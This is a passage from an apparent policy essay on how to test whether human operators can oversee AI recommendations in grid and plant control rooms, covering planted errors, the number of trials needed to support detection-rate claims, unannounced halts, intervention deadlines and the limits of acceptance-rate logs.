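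A test that is too easy can also make a flawed system seem acceptable. The rule should therefore require the company to give the regulator the test conditions and the errors operators missed, and should specify what happens after a failure. If its operators fail, the company could lose the right to count them as a safeguard. It would then have to restrict the AI with fixed limits, or use it only where mistakes do little harm.

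### What a test should measure

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person recognises a wrong output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes when the AI is wrong and relies on it when it is right. At best, the two together then outperform either alone.

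A company can test handover by halting the AI without warning, and error detection by planting errors. To test synergy, it has to compare results with and without the operator. Suppose an AI working alone makes 10 harmful mistakes in 1,000 simulated decisions. An operator reviews the same decisions and corrects 4 of the mistakes, but also replaces 6 good recommendations with harmful ones, which raises the total to 12. If the company counted only corrected errors, it would credit the operator with 4 corrections and overlook the 6 new mistakes.

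### Planted errors and how many are enough

Planted errors keep operators attentive and let a company estimate the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch. In a simulator, these errors can include actions too dangerous to display in a working control room.

Catching a few wrong recommendations in a test is weak evidence that operators can do so reliably. Suppose a company claims that its operators detect more than 90% of wrong recommendations. An operator whose true detection rate is exactly 90% does not meet that claim, but would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching five out of five.

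The test has to be long enough that this operator would rarely pass. If p is the true detection rate and the n trials are independent, the probability of catching every error is pⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5% when p is 0.9:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The company therefore needs 29 detections in 29 trials. An operator whose true detection rate is exactly 90% would have a 5.2% chance of passing if the test required 28 out of 28, and a 4.7% chance if it required 29 out of 29.

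| Claimed detection rate | Trials needed without a single miss |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

Good operators will often fail this test. One who detects 95% of errors exceeds the 90% claimed but has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A company can allow for this with a longer test, which supports the same claim of more than 90% while permitting one miss in 46 trials or two in 61. It has to choose the length before the test starts. If it instead repeats the 29-trial test until an operator passes, someone who detects only 90% of errors has about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

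The calculation also requires independent trials. If all 29 errors are outdated line limits, an operator who spots the pattern after the third will catch the rest, and the test shows only that the operator can find outdated limits. The errors should differ in type, place and time of day, and include some that the physics-based check cannot find. The result then applies to errors of those kinds, but is weak evidence of how the operator would handle a failure nobody thought to include.

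Operators also search harder for errors when they expect to find them. At ten errors a day in the simulator, 29 trials take about three days, but errors on a real shift are far rarer. A more realistic test might contain one error in every 50 recommendations, so it would need 1,450 recommendations, or more than 72 hours at three minutes each. If the company planted one error a day in the control room, where five operators share the desk, each operator would need about 145 days to see 29. A company could use the simulator to find out whether operators can recognise the errors, and the slower control-room test to find out whether they do so on an ordinary night.

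An operator who rejects every recommendation will catch all 29 errors, so the company also has to set a maximum for the share of good recommendations that operators reject.

### Unannounced halts and time to intervene

In an unannounced halt, an instructor takes the AI out of service without telling the operator when. The instructor records how long the operator takes to notice, whether the fallback starts, and how long the plant or grid takes to reach a stable state. Some halts should come with a clear message, but in others the AI should freeze with its last recommendation still on the screen, because that is harder to notice.

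A simulator can test the operator this way, but it cannot show whether the selector in the real plant is wired correctly. To check the wiring, the company has to halt the real system. The company can start with an advisory tool, where a halt does little harm, and test closed-loop systems when demand is low and reserves are ample. The shift supervisor and the grid operator should know the time in advance and be able to call off the test. Operators should know that such tests take place, or they may suspect a trick the next time the AI really fails.

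Halts on real equipment are too rare to produce results quickly. At one a month, 29 successful halts take almost two and a half years. Three plants with the same equipment and training could pool their results and finish in ten months, but a fault in one plant's wiring would be easy to miss in the pooled figure.

For both kinds of test, the clock should start when the AI goes wrong, not when the operator notices, because noticing may take longest. It should stop when the correction takes effect on the equipment. It is better to count a trial as a success only if the correction took effect before the deadline, because an average time can be misleading. Suppose the operator has five minutes before a line disconnects. If 4 of 29 corrections took longer than that, the operator was too late 14% of the time, even if the average was three minutes. With trials counted this way, the 29-trial rule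 applies to the whole process of noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting.

### What records of accepted and rejected advice can show

Companies with an advisory system can easily count how often operators accept its recommendations. A high rate might mean that the AI is good, that operators have stopped checking, or both. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the operator rejects, and r the share of correct ones that the operator rejects. The acceptance rate is

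A = 1 − e·c − (1 − e)·r

The company knows A and wants to know c, but A also depends on e and r. Suppose three operators each receive 10,000 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

| Operator | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 9 of 10 | 0 | 99.91% |
| Rejects one occasionally, without checking | 0 of 10 | 9 | 99.91% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% |

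The first two operators have the same acceptance rate, although one catches 90% of the errors and the other catches none. Even the first and third operators' rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A low acceptance rate is no more informative, as Britain's skip rates showed.

To learn more, the company has to find out afterwards which recommendations were right. Checking a small sample of the accepted ones is not enough, because at this error rate a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing any errors. Software can instead recalculate every recommendation overnight using corrected data, which for line C means the engineers' lower limit. Engineers can then count the wrong recommendations that operators accepted.

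The record should also show which studies the operator ran and how long the decision took. If a check takes three minutes, an operator who accepts most recommendations within ten seconds is not doing it each time. A slow acceptance is only weak evidence that the operator did the check, because they may have been on the phone.

The six months of logs that the EU requires may be too short for this purpose. At 100 recommendations a day and one error in 1,000, the logs would contain about 18 wrong recommendations. If operators had rejected all 18, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that they catch more than about 85% of errors. It would need roughly ten months of logs to collect 29 wrong recommendations. If the vendor retrains the model in that time, the new version may make different errors, and the company would have to start counting again.
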